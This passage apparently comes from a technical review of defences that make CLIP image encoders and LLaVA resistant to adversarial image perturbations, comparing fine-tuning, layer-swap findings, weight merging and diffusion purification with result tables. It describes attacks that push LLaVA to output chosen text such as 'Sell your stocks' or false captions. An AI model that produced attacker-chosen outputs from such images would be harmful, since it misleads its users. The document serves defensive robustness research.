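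Their ablation also shows that most of the benefit comes from FARE's term. At a budget of 2/255, that term alone gives 37.7% classification accuracy under attack, the caption term alone gives 33.7%, and both together give 38.9%. The row with class labels in place of captions shows 26.5%, but its scores for classification, captioning and question answering are all identical to the paper's scores for PMG-AFT. If the row is in fact PMG-AFT, which matches predictions instead of image vectors, then the text wasn't the only thing that changed. In a cleaner swap, Waseda and colleagues found a difference of 2.5 points between labels and captions.

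AdvLoRA reduces the number of weights to train by using low-rank adaptation, which freezes each large weight matrix and learns a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices. For a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix and a correction of rank 8, this means training 16,384 numbers instead of 1,048,576. This saves memory but does not by itself protect clean accuracy, because a low-rank correction can still be large and may change the directions that separate two unseen classes.

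### How much accuracy comes back

Nie and colleagues compared three of the older methods under the same conditions. They fine-tuned each encoder on ImageNet at a budget of 4/255 and tested it on 16 classification datasets with AutoAttack at the same budget. The last two columns are calculated from their averages.

| Encoder | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy | Recovered share | Clean cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
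| Original CLIP | 69.8% | 0.0% | – | – |
| TeCoA | 49.6% | 48.2% | 69% | 20.2 points |
| TGA-ZSR | 56.3% | 50.2% | 72% | 13.5 points |
| FARE | 56.2% | 52.8% | 76% | 13.6 points |

By these figures, retraining restores about three quarters of the accuracy lost to the attack. But it also lowers accuracy on clean images. TeCoA loses more than a quarter of CLIP's clean accuracy, and FARE loses almost a fifth. The averages include ImageNet, which the encoders were trained on, and the attack used was one component of AutoAttack, the improved PGD with cross-entropy loss. The strength of that attack is discussed later, with the tests that use informed attackers.

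Results for image-text retrieval are similar. Nie and colleagues had the models rank captions for photographs in the Flickr30k collection and counted how often a correct caption came first. The original CLIP scored 86.0% on clean photographs and 0.1% on photographs attacked at 4/255. FARE scored 78.3% on clean photographs, 7.7 points below the original CLIP, and 77.3% on attacked ones, a recovered share of 90%.

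Schlarmann and colleagues, who developed FARE, report much weaker recovery. They used the large ViT-L/14 encoder with the same training images and the same budget, and attacked it with two versions of improved PGD, one aimed at specific wrong classes. Across 13 unseen datasets, the original CLIP averaged 73.1% accuracy on clean images and 0.0% on attacked images, while FARE averaged 61.1% and 32.4%. The recovered share is therefore 44%. The table compares this result with others for the same methods (average clean accuracy / average attacked accuracy, in percent).

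| Study | Training images | Test budget | TeCoA | TGA-ZSR | FARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | ImageNet | 4/255 | 49.6 / 48.2 | 56.3 / 50.2 | 56.2 / 52.8 |
| Schlarmann and colleagues | ImageNet | 4/255 | 54.2 / 31.9 | – | 61.1 / 32.4 |
| Waseda and colleagues | ImageNet | 4/255 | 43.3 / 21.8 | 51.1 / 10.3 | 50.3 / 22.4 |
| Wang and colleagues | COCO | 4/255 | 40.4 / 16.5 | – | 58.3 / 21.6 |
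| Zhang, Huang and colleagues | Tiny-ImageNet | 1/255 | 43.1 / 26.0 | 54.6 / 31.5 | 58.7 / 17.9 |

The rows also differ in encoder size and test sets, so small differences between them mean little. But FARE's gap between clean and attacked accuracy is much larger in the second row (28.7 points) than in the first (3.4 points), and the two results call for different remedies. If the first is right, FARE loses nearly as much accuracy on clean images as it does under attack, and the remaining task is to recover clean accuracy. If the second is right, the attack still causes most of the loss.

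The ranking also depends on the size of the perturbation, so a method that does best at 1/255 may help little at 4/255. At 1/255, TGA-ZSR is far ahead of FARE under attack in the last row, and its own paper reports a lead of 23.84 points, with clean accuracy 3.41 points lower. At 4/255, Waseda and colleagues found that TGA-ZSR's accuracy under attack was less than half of FARE's.

### Retrained encoders inside LLaVA

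Schlarmann and colleagues also replaced the original image encoder in LLaVA-1.5 with their retrained ones and changed nothing else. They scored captions with CIDEr, which measures overlap with human captions, gives more weight to distinctive phrases, and can exceed 100. They scored answers to questions by accuracy in percent. Each cell gives the clean score and the score under attack at 4/255.

| Encoder in LLaVA | COCO captions | Flickr30k captions | VQAv2 questions | TextVQA questions |
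|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 / 3.1 | 77.5 / 1.0 | 74.5 / 0.0 | 37.1 / 0.0 |
| TeCoA | 88.3 / 35.3 | 48.6 / 19.5 | 63.2 / 31.7 | 20.7 / 9.3 |
| FARE | 102.4 / 40.9 | 61.6 / 22.8 | 68.3 / 30.5 | 27.6 / 10.9 |

FARE recovers 34% of the lost score on COCO captions and 41% on VQAv2, a general set of questions about photographs. These percentages are approximate because the attacked scores come from 500 random images per dataset, while the clean scores come from all the images. On clean inputs, FARE is the better replacement encoder. It lowers the VQAv2 score by 6.2 points, compared with 11.3 for TeCoA, and the COCO score by 13.1 CIDEr points, compared with 27.2. This would be expected if TeCoA's training had distorted the features that LLaVA's language model had learned to use.

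The clean score drops most on TextVQA, whose questions require reading text in the image. FARE loses about a quarter of the clean score on TextVQA, compared with a twelfth on VQAv2. Text consists of fine detail, and an encoder trained to ignore small pixel changes may well lose some of that detail.

Losses are smaller on other clean tests. On a set of science questions with images, LLaVA's accuracy fell from 64.5% to 62.3% with FARE and to 59.9% with TeCoA. The retraining was meant to stop attackers from inducing false descriptions, but it also makes LLaVA produce somewhat more of them without an attack. On POPE, which tests whether a model claims to see objects that are absent, LLaVA's F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) fell from 84.5 to 76.3 with FARE and to 72.2 with TeCoA.

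Schlarmann and colleagues also tried to make LLaVA output exact sentences, such as "Sell your stocks", using 10,000 attack steps per image. All 150 attempts at 4/255 succeeded with the original encoder, but none succeeded with either encoder trained at that perturbation size. This is a strong result against an attacker who wants a particular output, but the caption can still be wrong when such an attack fails. Attacks that sought any wrong description cut FARE's COCO score from 102.4 to 40.9.

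The measured recovery depends as much on which model the attacker used to compute the perturbation. Schlarmann and colleagues crafted images against LLaVA with its original encoder, then tested them on LLaVA with FARE, which had a COCO score of 105.3. The repair recovers 91% of the lost score on those images and 34% when the perturbations are made for the repaired model.

Wang and colleagues repeated the encoder replacement with FARE, TeCoA and their own method, DAFT, all trained on COCO photographs. Averaged over four question-answering datasets, LLaVA with the original encoder scored 55.3% on clean images and 0.4% on images attacked at 4/255. It scored 47.5% and 24.5% with DAFT, and 48.1% and 23.6% with FARE. The average caption scores were 102.4 and 3.1 with the original encoder, 80.8 and 32.7 with DAFT, and 82.7 and 30.6 with FARE. DAFT therefore recovered about 44% of the score lost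 to the attack on questions and 30% on captions.

The advantage over FARE in question answering is 0.9 points. Wang and colleagues attacked 1,000 samples in each of the four datasets, so each model's average has a sampling error of roughly 0.7 points, and the lead could be due to chance. They used the same samples for both models, which reduces the error by an unknown amount. On VizWiz, which contains blind people's questions about their own photographs, every retrained encoder unexpectedly raised the clean score, from 38.8% to about 42.5%. The right answer to many of these questions is "unanswerable", and a model that picks up less detail from the picture may give that answer more often.

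### Training images, budget and unfamiliar pictures

The choice of training images seems to matter more than the choice between recent losses. Schlarmann and colleagues trained FARE on ImageNet, and Wang and colleagues trained it on the smaller COCO collection, with the same encoder architecture, training budget and two types of attack. The ImageNet version averages 62.6% on clean images and 31.0% on attacked ones across the 11 datasets that both groups tested, while the COCO version averages 58.3% and 21.6%. The two versions therefore differ by more than nine points under attack, whereas DAFT improves on FARE by 1.4 points on the same datasets. It is unclear how much of the nine-point difference comes from the number of images, their content or the length of training.

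Developers can adjust the trade-off between clean and attacked accuracy more predictably by changing the perturbation budget used in training. When Schlarmann and colleagues trained FARE at 2/255 instead of 4/255, the loss in clean accuracy fell from 12.0 points to 6.1. Accuracy under attacks at 2/255 dropped only slightly, from 45.9% to 43.1%, but accuracy under attacks at 4/255 dropped from 32.4% to 20.5%. The smaller budget is the better choice for a developer who is confident that attacks will stay within 2/255, but attackers have no reason to keep to that limit.

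The change in clean accuracy varied widely by dataset. With FARE trained at 4/255, accuracy on Caltech's everyday objects rose slightly, from 83.3% to 84.7%. It fell from 77.9% to 63.8% on car models, from 79.2% to 58.1% on flower species, and from 62.6% to 18.3% on EuroSAT's satellite images, where guessing would give 10%. TeCoA did worse than FARE on cars and flowers (37.9% and 38.4%) but better on ImageNet, where it scored 75.2% against the original model's 74.9%. Testing only on images like those used in training would miss most of the damage.

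Average accuracy under attack can also include scores that don't reflect recognition. PCAM is a set of tissue images split roughly evenly between two classes. Waseda and colleagues report that FARE scores 48.0% on it, both clean and attacked, which is the pattern of a model that gives every image the same answer regardless of perturbation. Schlarmann and colleagues found 50.0% clean and 50.2% attacked, and PCAM contributes almost 4 of the 32.4 points in FARE's attacked average. PCAM is also why QT-AFT appears to lose to FARE on the larger encoder, since without it QT-AFT leads under attack by 24.3% to 23.5%.

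Some of the loss in clean accuracy may be unrelated to attacks. As a control, Zhang, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on clean Tiny-ImageNet images. This model averaged 52.7% on the 15 unseen datasets, less than the 58.7% for FARE, which was trained on attacked images. TeCoA, which uses labels like the control but trains on attacked images, averaged 43.1%. Narrow training data and class labels therefore seem to reduce clean accuracy on their own, with attacks reducing it further. The comparison does not include CLIP before fine-tuning, so it cannot show how much of the total loss comes from each cause.

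## Experiments that swap layers to find where clean accuracy is lost

Adversarial fine-tuning changes every layer of CLIP's image encoder. Some of those changes may lower clean accuracy while doing little against attacks, and a developer could undo them. Nie and colleagues looked for such changes by building hybrids of ordinary CLIP and a fine-tuned CLIP.

The encoder cuts an image into square patches, and an embedding layer turns each patch into a vector. These vectors then pass through a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention module mixes information between patches, and a small network then processes each patch's vector separately. The encoder adds each module's output to that module's input (a residual connection), so information can bypass any single module.

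Nie and colleagues started from ordinary CLIP and replaced its embedding layer with FARE's, then also replaced the first attention module, and so on towards the output. After each replacement, they measured clean accuracy and accuracy under attack at 4/255, using the improved PGD from AutoAttack. They did the same with TeCoA's layers.

On Caltech256, a dataset of images of everyday objects, ordinary CLIP has 0% accuracy under attack. Replacing its embedding layer with FARE's raises this to 55.0%, and also replacing its first attention module raises it to 80.7%. Replacing the remaining layers adds little. The pattern was the same on Caltech101, STL10, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with both FARE's and TeCoA's layers.

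A separate measurement also points to the first block. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares how two layers arrange the same set of images:

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(KHLH)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(KHKH)\,\mathrm{tr}(LHLH)}}$$

K contains the similarity between every pair of images at one layer, L contains the same for the other layer, and H subtracts the averages. The result is close to 1 if the same images are similar at both layers. FARE's first block resembles no layer of ordinary CLIP, while the early blocks of ordinary CLIP resemble FARE's third to sixth blocks. Nie and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned encoder extracts edges and textures a few blocks later than ordinary CLIP does.

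The effect on clean accuracy depends on the images. On ImageNet, which FARE was trained on, clean accuracy falls as the early layers are swapped in, while attacked accuracy rises. On the four additional object datasets, clean accuracy falls early and then levels off. But on Flowers102, Food101 and StanfordCars, both clean and attacked accuracy keep falling as the middle and deep layers are swapped in, so FARE's deep layers are worse than the original ones on both measures. Nie and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since the deep layers combine visual details into objects and FARE adjusted them only on ImageNet's objects. This fits the losses that Schlarmann and colleagues measured for FARE, which were large on flowers and cars but absent on Caltech's everyday objects.

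### What the early layers do differently

The embedding layer is a convolution, which multiplies the pixels of each patch by fixed patterns of weights. Nie and colleagues used a Fourier transform to split those patterns into coarse and fine components, then subtracted the strength of each component in ordinary CLIP from its strength in FARE. FARE's weights respond more to coarse shapes and less to fine detail than CLIP's do. FARE's layer therefore acts as a low-pass filter, weakening any part of a perturbation that varies quickly from pixel to pixel.

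The first attention module of FARE gives nearly the same output for any image. Its outputs for 500 random images had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 to its output for a plain white image, compared with 0.37 in ordinary CLIP. For pairs of unrelated photographs, the similarity was 0.985 in FARE, 0.98 in TeCoA and 0.37 in ordinary CLIP. Because the module's output barely depends on the image, it can't pass on much of a perturbation either, although at a similarity of 0.95 the part of the output that differs can still be about 31% as long as the whole vector.

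In attention maps, the module concentrates on bright, empty background. Nie and colleagues suggest that white regions absorb small perturbations. This is only partly convincing, because a convolution is linear, so the same perturbation shifts the vector of a white patch by as much as that of a grey one. White pixels restrict the attacker only because they can't get any brighter. They also calculated Shapley values for the module's attention heads, the parallel units that make it up. A head's Shapley value is its average contribution to accuracy under attack over many combinations of heads. The heads that attended most to white regions contributed most. This supports a causal role for those heads, but it doesn't show whether they help because they attend to white or because their output is nearly constant.

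*CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) gives a compatible explanation based on measurements of the whole encoder. Adversarial fine-tuning makes the encoder orders of magnitude less sensitive to pixel changes, and the paper argues that this also makes it less expressive. FARE keeps more of the original sensitivity than TeCoA or PMG-AFT and is less robust than either at the small perturbation budget the paper tested.

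### R-Adapt: imitating the early layers and freezing the rest

Nie and colleagues turned these findings into a repair, R-Adapt, which leaves all of CLIP's weights as they are. It blurs the image slightly before the embedding layer by reducing the strength of each frequency:

$$\tilde{x} = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\left(\mathcal{F}(x) \odot \exp\left(-\frac{D^2}{2D_0^2}\right)\right)$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the Fourier transform, D is the distance from the lowest frequency, and the cutoff $D_0$ is usually 40. On a 224×224 image, this filter is equivalent to a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of about 0.9 pixels. It removes 98% of the finest horizontal or vertical stripes but leaves broad shapes almost unchanged, including any broad pattern an attacker adds.

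R-Adapt also changes the output $h^{(1)}$ of the first attention module to

$$\hat{h}^{(1)} = \alpha A + \beta h^{(1)}$$

where A, the anchor, holds one fixed vector for each position in the image and is the same for every image. If β is 0, the module's output is constant, and information about the picture reaches the later layers only through the residual connection.

There are three ways to obtain the anchor. The simplest, which needs no training, is to feed a white image to ordinary CLIP and record the output of its first attention module. If a fine-tuned model such as FARE is available, the developer can record that model's output for the white image instead and insert it into ordinary CLIP. The third method, R-Adapt+, starts from ordinary CLIP's output and trains only the anchor, for ten epochs on 2,000 attacked ImageNet images with their labels. FARE's training uses 640 times as many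 images.

The table gives averages over the same 16 datasets as before, with the same attack at 4/255. In that setting, ordinary CLIP scored 69.8% on clean images and 0.0% on attacked ones. The last two columns are calculated from the averages in the table.

| Source of the anchor | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy | Recovered share | Clean cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 66.2% | 48.4% | 69% | 3.6 points |
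| TeCoA | 65.5% | 53.8% | 77% | 4.3 points |
| TGA-ZSR | 65.7% | 51.4% | 74% | 4.1 points |
| FARE | 64.5% | 55.6% | 80% | 5.3 points |
| Training on 2,000 images (R-Adapt+) | 67.0% | 57.2% | 82% | 2.8 points |

FARE itself recovered 76% but lost 13.6 points of clean accuracy. Taking only an anchor from FARE and leaving CLIP's weights unchanged avoids more than 8 points of that loss. The figures under attack are less certain than the clean ones because R-Adapt's attack results contain irregularities, discussed with the tests against informed attackers, while clean accuracy doesn't depend on attack strength.

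The training-free version fits the proposed explanation less well than the others. It sets α to 1.2 and β to −0.8, so it subtracts most of the module's output. The result still varies with the image, about 80% as strongly as in ordinary CLIP but in the opposite direction. Insensitivity to the input therefore cannot fully explain why this version works.

Nie and colleagues also tested the filter and the anchor separately. Each cell gives clean and then attacked accuracy, in percent.

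| Dataset | Neither part | Anchor only | Filter only | Both parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 | 88.1 / 0.0 | 88.3 / 44.2 | 87.3 / 57.5 | 86.9 / 82.5 |
| Food101 | 90.8 / 0.0 | 84.1 / 16.3 | 85.8 / 30.3 | 80.6 / 71.3 |
| SUN397 | 66.8 / 0.0 | 67.2 / 17.6 | 64.9 / 27.9 | 65.9 / 58.2 |
| EuroSAT | 54.8 / 0.0 | 42.2 / 1.8 | 52.0 / 16.8 | 46.2 / 36.7 |

The two parts work much better together than separately. On Food101, their separate gains add up to 46.6 points, but combining them gains 71.3. The table also shows that the drop in clean accuracy, though small on average, varies widely by dataset. It is only about a point on Caltech256 and on SUN397, a set of scenes, but 10.2 points on Food101 and 8.6 on EuroSAT's satellite images.

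R-Adapt+ recovers less when classes differ only in small details. On StanfordCars, its attacked accuracy is 45.9%, 25 points below its clean accuracy. Of the training lengths that Nie and colleagues tried, ten epochs gave the best attacked accuracy on three of the four test datasets they report. If they chose ten epochs for that reason, the averages somewhat favour R-Adapt+.

In image-text retrieval on Flickr30k, R-Adapt+ ranked a correct caption first for 83.6% of clean photographs, compared with 86.0% for ordinary CLIP and 78.3% for FARE. On attacked photographs, R-Adapt+ scored 79.7% at 2/255 and 77.5% at 4/255, while FARE scored 77.8% and 77.3%. Both methods recover about 90% of the lost accuracy at 4/255, so the advantage of R-Adapt+ over FARE at that budget is almost entirely on clean photographs.

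### What layer swaps can establish about causes

The Caltech256 result shows that resistant early layers are enough, on that test, to make a mostly ordinary encoder resistant, but not that they are necessary. Nie and colleagues always replaced layers from the input onwards, and never put FARE's deep layers behind CLIP's original early ones. In *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, Siddiqui and Breuel (2021) ran part of this missing test on older networks, retraining different portions of VGG and ResNet image classifiers with and without attacked images. Retraining only the high-level layers did not make the networks resistant, because attacks had already changed the output of the early layers so much that later layers could not classify it consistently.

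A hybrid also joins layers that were not trained together. If its clean accuracy falls partway through the replacement, the cause may be a poor fit between the two sets of layers rather than a defect in the layers just added. This objection mostly does not apply to the Flowers102 result, because clean accuracy is lower with the complete FARE encoder, whose layers fit together, than with only the early layers replaced.

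A swap can also mislead about where robustness comes from. In *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training*, Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022) trained one image classifier on both clean and attacked ImageNet images. It used the same 86 million weights for both kinds of image, except for the classification token, a learned vector of 768 numbers that the network processes alongside the patches. With the token for clean images, the classifier scored 83.56% on clean images and 0.01% on attacked ones. With the token for attacked images, it scored 77.69% and 49.87%. The token only switches between behaviours that the shared weights had learned from attacked images, so the swap does not show that the token contains the robustness. Nie and colleagues' result is stronger evidence of where robustness comes from, because the deep layers in their early hybrids came from ordinary CLIP, which had no adversarial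 training.

Other studies differ on the best layer to repair. *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (Islam, Chacko and colleagues, 2025) compares the vectors that an ordinary image classifier produces for 500 pairs of clean and attacked images. The vectors within a pair stayed similar through the first three layers, drifted apart in the middle layers and diverged sharply in the last three. This suggests that a repair near the input has the least damage to undo. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026), a test-time defence for CLIP, works best when it edits layer 6 and considerably worse at earlier or later layers. Both findings can hold, because the layer where a test-time correction works best need not be the layer where fine-tuning produces its robustness.

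No independent group appears to have repeated the layer swaps on CLIP. The project's GitHub page, *R-Adapt* by Summu77, still listed the code as "coming soon" in mid-March 2026.

### Averaging the original and the robust weights

A developer who already has a robust model can also try to regain clean accuracy by averaging weights across all layers. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) did this with CLIP, for changes in the type of image and not for attacks. It combines the pretrained weights $\theta_0$ with fine-tuned weights $\theta_1$ as

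$$(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

On ImageNet and five related datasets, some value of α gave higher accuracy than either model alone.

Combining the weights of two models depends on the models having a common origin. When Rebuffi and colleagues averaged two classifiers trained separately, one on clean images and one on attacked images, mixing in any amount of the other model lowered both clean and attacked accuracy. Averaging only the two tokens of their jointly trained classifier smoothly traded clean accuracy for attacked accuracy. *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) fine-tuned a single robust classifier against other kinds of attack, and in a few cases the average of two versions was more robust than either. Adversarially fine-tuned CLIP starts from CLIP's own weights, so the two models have a common origin.

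Against attacks, plain averaging mostly trades one accuracy for the other. Dong, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Tug-of-War No More*, merged one CLIP model fine-tuned on clean images with another fine-tuned on attacked images, and found that the trade-off was nearly a straight line. Their alternative merges selectively. For each model they take its task vector τ, the difference between its weights and the pretrained ones, and shrink the entries that would interfere with the other model's objective. Papernotes' *Tug-of-War No More*, an unofficial summary, gives the formula as

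$$\theta = \theta_0 + \lambda\,(M_{nat} \odot \tau_{nat}) + (1-\lambda)\,(M_{rob} \odot \tau_{rob})$$

The mask $M_{nat}$ is close to 0 for weights where the attacked-image objective has a large gradient, and close to 1 for the rest. $M_{rob}$ is defined the same way, but with the gradient of the clean-image objective.

The following figures are second-hand, from Papernotes. They are averages over 14 datasets, with AutoAttack at 2/255.

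| Encoder | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FARE | 65.5% | 43.0% |
| PMG-AFT (the robust model used in the merge) | 64.5% | 45.7% |
| Plain merging | 66.6% | 44.5% |
| Selective merging | 69.2% | 47.7% |

Compared with PMG-AFT, plain merging raises clean accuracy by 2.1 points but lowers accuracy under attack by 1.2 points, while selective merging raises both. Replacing the model fine-tuned on clean images with ordinary CLIP lowered the sum of the two accuracies from 116.9 to 114.9, so most of the benefit doesn't require that extra model. The summary doesn't give ordinary CLIP's clean accuracy, so we can't calculate how much clean accuracy is lost.

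Selective merging and R-Adapt+ can be roughly compared by their gains over FARE. At 2/255, selective merging beats FARE by 3.7 points on clean images and 4.7 on attacked ones, while R-Adapt+ beats it by 10.8 and 7.2 points in Nie and colleagues' tests. But the FARE model in those tests had a clean accuracy of only 56.2%, so R-Adapt+ had far more clean accuracy to regain.

Better training may also make plain weight averaging unnecessary. *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (2024) introduced PMG-AFT and reports that, across 16 datasets, it has higher clean accuracy and higher accuracy under attack than every baseline, including weight averaging. Dong and colleagues' selective merge further improves a PMG-AFT model, so a developer can use both methods.

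## Experiments that clean the input when the model is used

Fine-tuning and weight merging both produce a new model. A test-time defence keeps the existing model and treats each image, or its vector, as it arrives. This avoids training but adds time to every use. The defence also has to handle clean images, because incoming images aren't labelled to show which ones an attacker has altered.

### Purification with a diffusion model

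DiffPure, a method from 2022, first adds random noise to the image, up to a fixed diffusion time of 0.075. This noise is much larger than the perturbation, so it hides the attacker's fine pattern, but it leaves the main shapes visible. A diffusion model then removes the noise in small steps. Because the model learned to do this from natural images, it fills in detail typical of such images, and the attacker's pattern is unlikely to reappear.

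A fixed time can be too short for one image and too long for another, so DiffCAP, the method of Fu and colleagues, chooses the time separately for each image:

1. Compute the image's vector with CLIP's encoder.
2. Advance the time by 0.01, add the corresponding noise, and compute the vector again.
3. If the cosine similarity between the last two vectors is below 0.96, repeat step 2. Otherwise stop.
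4. Run the diffusion model from that time back to 0.

DiffCAP keeps more of the picture than DiffPure because it stops earlier. In captioning tests at 4/255, the mean squared difference between DiffCAP's output and the clean image was about a third of DiffPure's.

CLIPure corrects the image's vector in CLIP's space rather than its pixels. It estimates how probable the vector is for an ordinary image and moves it towards more probable values. According to *ATAC* (Su and Balogh, 2025), one version bases the estimate on a diffusion model and another on cosine similarity. Like DiffPure, CLIPure uses the same diffusion time for every image.

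### What DiffCAP's threshold assumes about the attack

Fu and colleagues derive the threshold of 0.96 from 100 clean images and an attacked copy of each. They add noise to both sets in steps and calculate how similar each image's vector is to its vector at the previous step. Once the similarities of the two sets are statistically indistinguishable, they use the mean similarity for the clean images as the threshold.

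The defender therefore needs examples of the attack in advance. A stronger attack might keep the two sets apart for longer, and a threshold calibrated on weaker examples would then stop the noise too early. The threshold was stable in other checks, though none of them varied the attack. It stayed at 0.958 ± 0.003 with 100, 200 or 300 pairs, and ranged from 0.956 to 0.967 across five CLIP encoders. It was 0.95 when calibrated on ImageNet photographs and 0.97 when calibrated on sketches.

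The procedure also assumes that noise moves an attacked vector more than a clean one until the noise drowns out the perturbation, but weak noise can move the attacked vector less. *ReACT-CLIP* (Malik, Aremu and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier findings that attacked vectors can look stable under weak noise and become unstable only under stronger noise. If an attacked image behaves this way, DiffCAP could stop after its first step with much of the perturbation intact. That step adds noise of about 0.02 of the brightness range, if the diffusion model's pixel values run from −1 to 1, which is also the weak noise level used in *ReACT-CLIP*.

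Early stopping may be why Fu and colleagues impose their minimum time for budgets above 4/255. In practice, a defender doesn't know the budget, so they would have to impose the minimum on every image, including the clean ones.

### Captions and answers after purification

Fu and colleagues tested two models that write text, LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo, which also uses CLIP's image encoder. They attacked the undefended models with 100 steps of the improved PGD from AutoAttack, then purified the attacked images. Each cell below gives the score on clean images, at 2/255 and at 4/255. The number after TeCoA or FARE is its training budget in units of 1/255. Captions first, scored with CIDEr:

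| Defence | LLaVA, COCO | OpenFlamingo, COCO | LLaVA, Flickr30k | OpenFlamingo, Flickr30k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115.5 / 4.0 / 3.1 | 79.7 / 1.5 / 1.1 | 77.5 / 1.6 / 1.0 | 60.1 / 0.7 / 0.4 |
| TeCoA-2 | 98.4 / 44.2 / 30.3 | 73.5 / 31.6 / 21.2 | 57.1 / 23.2 / 15.3 | 49.5 / 14.1 / 9.5 |
| FARE-2 | 109.9 / 53.6 / 31.0 | 79.1 / 34.2 / 19.5 | 71.1 / 29.5 / 17.5 | 57.7 / 16.4 / 8.9 |
| TeCoA-4 | 88.3 / 50.9 / 35.3 | 66.9 / 28.5 / 21.6 | 48.6 / 27.9 / 19.5 | 40.9 / 12.0 / 10.3 |
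| FARE-4 | 102.4 / 57.1 / 40.9 | 74.1 / 30.9 / 22.8 | 61.6 / 31.4 / 22.8 | 51.4 / 15.7 / 10.5 |
| CLIPure | 115.1 / 4.9 / 3.4 | 80.8 / 6.6 / 5.3 | 76.9 / 2.1 / 1.5 | 59.3 / 4.7 / 3.5 |
| DiffPure | 106.5 / 108.4 / 105.0 | 74.9 / 73.4 / 72.3 | 65.5 / 66.4 / 63.2 | 49.8 / 49.2 / 50.3 |
| DiffCAP | 120.4 / 119.6 / 116.9 | 81.4 / 79.3 / 78.4 | 75.0 / 72.7 / 72.1 | 55.6 / 56.7 / 57.2 |

Answers to questions, in percent correct:

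| Defence | LLaVA, TextVQA | OpenFlamingo, TextVQA | LLaVA, VQAv2 | OpenFlamingo, VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.1 / 0.5 / 0.0 | 23.8 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 74.5 / 2.9 / 0.0 | 48.5 / 1.8 / 0.0 |
| TeCoA-2 | 24.1 / 12.1 / 8.8 | 16.6 / 3.5 / 2.1 | 66.9 / 33.8 / 21.8 | 46.2 / 23.5 / 20.5 |
| FARE-2 | 31.9 / 14.7 / 9.1 | 21.6 / 4.1 / 1.9 | 71.7 / 34.9 / 23.0 | 47.0 / 24.0 / 17.2 |
| TeCoA-4 | 20.7 / 12.6 / 9.3 | 15.4 / 2.1 / 1.8 | 63.2 / 41.0 / 31.7 | 44.8 / 23.6 / 21.3 |
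| FARE-4 | 27.6 / 15.8 / 10.9 | 18.6 / 3.4 / 2.9 | 68.3 / 40.7 / 30.5 | 46.1 / 23.6 / 21.0 |
| CLIPure | 36.1 / 2.1 / 1.4 | 20.5 / 6.8 / 8.8 | 73.3 / 4.6 / 2.1 | 47.3 / 18.8 / 17.5 |
| DiffPure | 20.9 / 22.0 / 22.2 | 13.6 / 13.2 / 13.5 | 67.3 / 65.8 / 66.0 | 45.1 / 43.5 / 43.6 |
| DiffCAP | 28.3 / 29.0 / 28.9 | 18.6 / 16.2 / 16.7 | 70.3 / 69.1 / 68.5 | 46.3 / 45.4 / 45.3 |

The recovered shares follow from these scores. Each cell gives the share at 2/255 and then at 4/255.

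| Model and dataset | TeCoA-4 | FARE-4 | DiffPure | DiffCAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo, COCO | 35% / 26% | 38% / 28% | 92% / 91% | 99% / 98% |
| OpenFlamingo, Flickr30k | 19% / 17% | 25% / 17% | 82% / 84% | 94% / 95% |
| LLaVA, COCO | 42% / 29% | 48% / 34% | 94% / 91% | 104% / 101% |
| LLaVA, Flickr30k | 35% / 24% | 39% / 28% | 85% / 81% | 94% / 93% |
| OpenFlamingo, TextVQA | 9% / 8% | 14% / 12% | 55% / 57% | 68% / 70% |
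| OpenFlamingo, VQAv2 | 47% / 44% | 47% / 43% | 89% / 90% | 93% / 93% |
| LLaVA, TextVQA | 33% / 25% | 42% / 29% | 59% / 60% | 78% / 78% |
| LLaVA, VQAv2 | 53% / 43% | 53% / 41% | 88% / 89% | 92% / 92% |

Purification looks two to three times as effective as retraining, but the two groups of methods faced different attacks. At 4/255, the LLaVA scores for the original encoder, TeCoA-4 and FARE-4 exactly match those of Schlarmann and colleagues, who computed their perturbations against each retrained encoder. DiffPure and DiffCAP had to remove perturbations made for a model without purification. The fairest comparison is therefore with the experiment in which Schlarmann and colleagues tested FARE on perturbations made for the original LLaVA. There, FARE recovered 91% of the COCO score, the same as DiffPure and about ten points less than DiffCAP. The discussion of informed attackers covers how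 purification fares against an attacker who allows for it.

The shares above 100% probably come from the choice of images. LLaVA's clean COCO score is 115.5 without DiffCAP and 120.4 with it, but the first score comes from Schlarmann and colleagues, who used all the images, and the second from Fu and colleagues, who sampled 500. When Fu and colleagues scored 100 clean images with and without DiffCAP, it lowered the score from 125.9 to 122.2. On their 100-image samples, with ordinary attacks at 8/255, DiffCAP recovered 98% of the score LLaVA lost on COCO, 92% on Flickr30k, 87% on VQAv2 and 52% on TextVQA.

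Both sets of results are weakest on TextVQA. With DiffCAP, LLaVA scores 28.3% on clean images and 28.9% on images attacked at 4/255, so the attack has little remaining effect. The remaining loss comes from purification, which blurs or redraws small lettering. DiffPure adds more noise and lowers the score on clean TextVQA images by 16.2 points, compared with 8.8 for DiffCAP.

About half of DiffCAP's lead over DiffPure comes from using less noise in general rather than from choosing the amount for each image. On LLaVA's COCO captions, DiffPure with its standard fixed diffusion time of 0.075 trailed DiffCAP by 11.2 points at 2/255 and 11.9 points at 4/255. Cutting the time to 0.020 reduced those gaps to 5.2 and 5.9 points. However, DiffPure with the shorter time trailed by 18.2 points at 8/255 in a test where the attacker accounted for the purification.

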